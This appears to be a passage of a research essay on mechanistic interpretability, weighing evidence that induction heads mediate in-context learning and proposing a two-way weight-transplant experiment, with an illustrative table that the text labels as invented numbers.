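In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads play a major role in it, and not only in literal copying. To test this, Chen and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the average loss over the first 50 tokens. A lower value means the model gains more from the earlier text. Deleting the top examples made both the head score and in-context learning worse, and repeating them improved both. They call this direct causal evidence for the link between induction heads and in-context learning.

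The retraining is direct evidence that the examples affect both the induction heads and in-context learning, but it doesn't show that the effect on in-context learning runs through the heads. Chen and colleagues restricted their scores to one head's parameters, but they didn't restrict the retraining in the same way. An XML file full of repeated tags can change the feed-forward layers and every other head in the same training step. If those changes improved in-context learning and the induction heads contributed nothing, the two curves could still move together. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible.

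Ablations in trained models make some mediation by induction heads likely. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing all the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on a task with artificial sequences. Zeroing the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters performed much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance. Other components also matter. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that zeroing the top induction head in Pythia-70M lowered a copying score by 1.41, while zeroing the feed-forward block in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

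These are all tests of copying or something close to it. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 1 billion parameters using a much weaker training signal for copying. The method, Hapax, ignores the loss on any token that could be predicted by continuing an earlier matching pair of tokens, which covered 31.7% of the training tokens. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 attention heads came to match repeated patterns strongly, compared with one in the Hapax model. By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

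To check that this wasn't the result of training on fewer tokens, Şahin and colleagues trained another model that ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it continued random sequences correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the Hapax model.

The Hapax model still learned tasks whose answers it couldn't copy, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing other countries paired with their capitals. Its average accuracy on 34 such tasks was 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the examples in the prompt never contained the right answer, Hapax scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The scores are low and the main comparison uses one seed, but two more seeds showed similar trends.

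Şahin and colleagues also measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, which is very close to the measure Chen and colleagues used. In ordinary training, it improved suddenly as copying developed. On tokens that copying couldn't predict, there was no sudden improvement, and the two models did about equally well. The joint change in the Pythia models may therefore show mainly that data that leads copying heads to form also improves copying. The heads probably mediate much of that improvement, but the wider claim about in-context learning needs other evidence.

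In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that, besides the induction heads that copy individual tokens, models have induction heads that copy whole words or phrases by meaning. These heads support tasks such as translating single words. When the researchers ablated the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

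One way to test mediation is to block the suspected route during training. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) describes experiments that train a model on 150 invented facts while keeping some of its parameters fixed, such as all those in the attention layers. The control freezes the same number of entries in each matrix, chosen at random. A similar experiment could freeze the induction heads while the model trains on repetitive text. If in-context learning improved as much as usual, changes in those heads wouldn't be necessary for the improvement. But the model might have learned by a route that it wouldn't have used if the heads had been free to change.

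### A proposed two-way transplant

Existing methods allow a fuller test, which would combine retraining with weight patching. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

1. Choose a behaviour, a group of training examples and a set of parameters. Select the parameters using different test questions from the ones that will measure the result.
2. From the same starting weights, train one model with the examples and another without them. Keep the seed and the order of the remaining data the same.
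3. Copy the chosen parameters from the model trained with the examples into the model trained without them, and measure the behaviour. Then start again from the original two models and copy in the opposite direction.
4. Repeat the transplants with random parameter sets and the whole experiment with other seeds. Also train models without an equally large group of random examples.

Suppose accuracy is 0.90 with the examples and 0.40 without them. The two transplants fill in the rest of this table.

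| Source of the chosen parameters | All other parameters from the model without the examples | All other parameters from the model with the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the examples | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Model with the examples | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Copying the chosen set into the model trained without the examples raises accuracy from 0.40 to 0.75, which restores 70% of the 0.50 gap. The reverse transplant lowers accuracy from 0.90 to 0.80, which removes 20% of the gap. The set is therefore largely sufficient for the effect of the examples but mostly not necessary. A researcher might conclude from the first transplant alone that the model stores the skill in these parameters, or from the second alone that they hardly matter.

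The reverse transplant also measures what all the other parameters can do. Only the chosen set comes from training without the examples, so the 0.80 shows that the other parameters alone close 80% of the gap. The shares of 70% and 80% add up to 150%, which means that the examples taught the model overlapping ways to do the task. If both transplants had given 0.40, neither group of parameters would have worked without the other's changes, and the chosen set would have been necessary but not sufficient.

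The 70% is hard to interpret without results from random sets of the same size. If those sets restored 5%, the choice of parameters would clearly matter, but if they restored 60%, almost any large set would work nearly as well. The comparison is stricter when the control sets resemble the chosen one. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses such controls for a group of heads in a model with 160 million parameters. Its control heads also attend to names and write strongly at the final position, and it tests them on new names and sentence templates. For a weight transplant, the control sets should also have changed by a similar amount during training.

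Percentages of a gap are also unreliable when the gap is small. *Beyond Learning* (2026) transplants modules between the language models Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 and uses the same measure of recovery. In one setting, the receiving model scored 6 before the transplant and 12 after it, while the donor scored 8. That counts as 300% recovery, although the transplant can't have restored more of the donor's ability than the donor had. Reporting the raw scores avoids this problem.

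In the Pythia experiments, a researcher would have to transplant the induction heads partway through training, because the models trained with and without the top examples end up with similar heads. They could copy the heads' weights into the delayed model at the step where the two models differ most. If the heads mediate the effect, the delayed model's in-context learning should largely catch up. Measuring in-context learning separately on tokens that copying can't predict would show whether the result extends beyond copying.

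### Obstacles

Separately trained models may arrange the same function differently, like the two product networks, or learn different functions. Wang and Murfet trained transformers to classify whether strings of brackets are correctly formed. Two rules fitted the training data equally well, one that checks the nesting and another that only counts opening and closing brackets. Across 100 models with different seeds and data orders, most learned to count but some learned to check the nesting. A weight from a model that counts has no obvious counterpart in one that checks nesting.

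Changing the data can itself cause such a switch. When Wang and Murfet added strings that were correctly nested except for extra closing brackets at the end, all 100 retrained models learned to count. Both rules give the right answer for these strings, so the training labels alone would not have revealed the change.

Transplants between the two models make more sense when both start from the same weights, because the initial weights partly determine which head takes on a role. Şahin and colleagues gave a model with random weights the output of a trained layer that contains previous-token heads. Some later heads, still untrained, then began to match repeated patterns slightly. Several of these were among the strongest such heads at the end of ordinary training, and two were among the top three in the Hapax model, which had the same starting weights. With another seed, different heads may take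 on the role, so the comparison across seeds should match heads by what they do and not by their position in the network.

Parts of a model also interact. In Pythia-160M, changing the data lowered one head's induction score by 0.26 while other heads became stronger, and these may have compensated for it. Transplanting a single head could therefore show almost no effect even if the heads together produce all of it. Testing every possible group of heads would take far too many transplants.

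The main practical obstacle is computing time. Chen and colleagues used about 800 hours on A100 processors, even though their largest retrained model had only 160 million parameters. The proposed design needs 15 training runs, because it uses five seeds for each of three versions of the data (complete, without the chosen examples, and without randomly selected ones). The transplants require no training and little computation. Fine-tuning an existing model would take far less computing time than training from scratch, but it would test only what the fine-tuning data added.

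### Experiments close to this design

The closest match is *Dynamic Weight Grafting* by Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned four language models on facts about invented films, then copied weights from each fine-tuned model into the original. The copied weights apply only while the model processes certain tokens. For example, the model can use the fine-tuned weights on the first actor's name and the original weights on the rest of the sentence.

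Using the fine-tuned weights only on the first actor's name and the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance. Using them everywhere else gave accuracy near zero. In some cases one of the two places was enough, so the model had two partly redundant ways to retrieve a fact.

A second experiment compared a model trained on each pair of actors in a single order, such as "Werner Herzog starred in a movie with Nicolas Cage", with one that also saw the reverse order. Language models trained on one order generally can't answer in the other, so the reversed sentences teach a specific ability. Nief and colleagues copied parts of the second model into the first at the last token. In Gemma and Llama 3, copying the attention output matrices and feed-forward layers from the last quarter of the network recovered most of the ability.

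This links known training sentences to particular matrices and then to an answer. The proposed design would add the reverse transplant for those matrices and for random sets of the same size. Nief and colleagues warn that mixing weights sometimes makes a model favour common words such as "the", so a transplant may fail because the parts don't fit together rather than because the fact is absent.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples. The experiment replaced the outputs of three attention heads in one model with those from a model fine-tuned on another subject. On average, this restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect, measured against outputs from the base model. Heads fine-tuned on different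 data can thus largely replace one another. But the swapped outputs may contain signals created by weights earlier in the network.

If training continues after a transplant, copying the weights may not be enough, because AdamW's running averages also affect later steps. Researchers doing a two-way transplant partway through training should therefore either measure behaviour immediately or copy the averages too. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) transplants training state between runs to study how a model picks up traits such as a preference for owls, using 15 combinations of trait and seed in two small language models.

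*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026), a follow-up to MDA, gives up the link to particular parameters so that it can study behaviour without a known circuit. It fits a linear formula that uses 75 activation features to predict whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request, then estimates how one training step on each of 200 examples would change the formula's coefficients. Leaving out examples that mainly affected unintended features raised accuracy after fine-tuning by up to 4.5 percentage points compared with using all the examples. But on a mixed set of harmful and harmless requests, the formula was right only 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common response. Its coefficients also describe a simplified copy of the model's behaviour and are not parameters of Llama.

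Researchers can also build the link between data and parameters into training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward neurons for Spanish. Text labelled as Spanish could update only these parameters and the word embeddings. They set the reserved parameters to zero while training on a quarter of the English text, so the model learned to work without them. Zero is usually an arbitrary comparison value, but it is less arbitrary here because the model had been trained with these parameters at zero.

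After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved parameters to zero and compared the result with a model trained without the labelled Spanish text. When some of the Spanish text had no label, zeroing removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering out the labelled text did, though it also made the model's English somewhat worse. The unlabelled Spanish text had mostly updated the reserved parameters too, even though it could update all the others. This is good evidence that the reserved parameters held most of what the model learned from the Spanish text. It doesn't show which parameters would hold a model's Spanish if none had been reserved for it.
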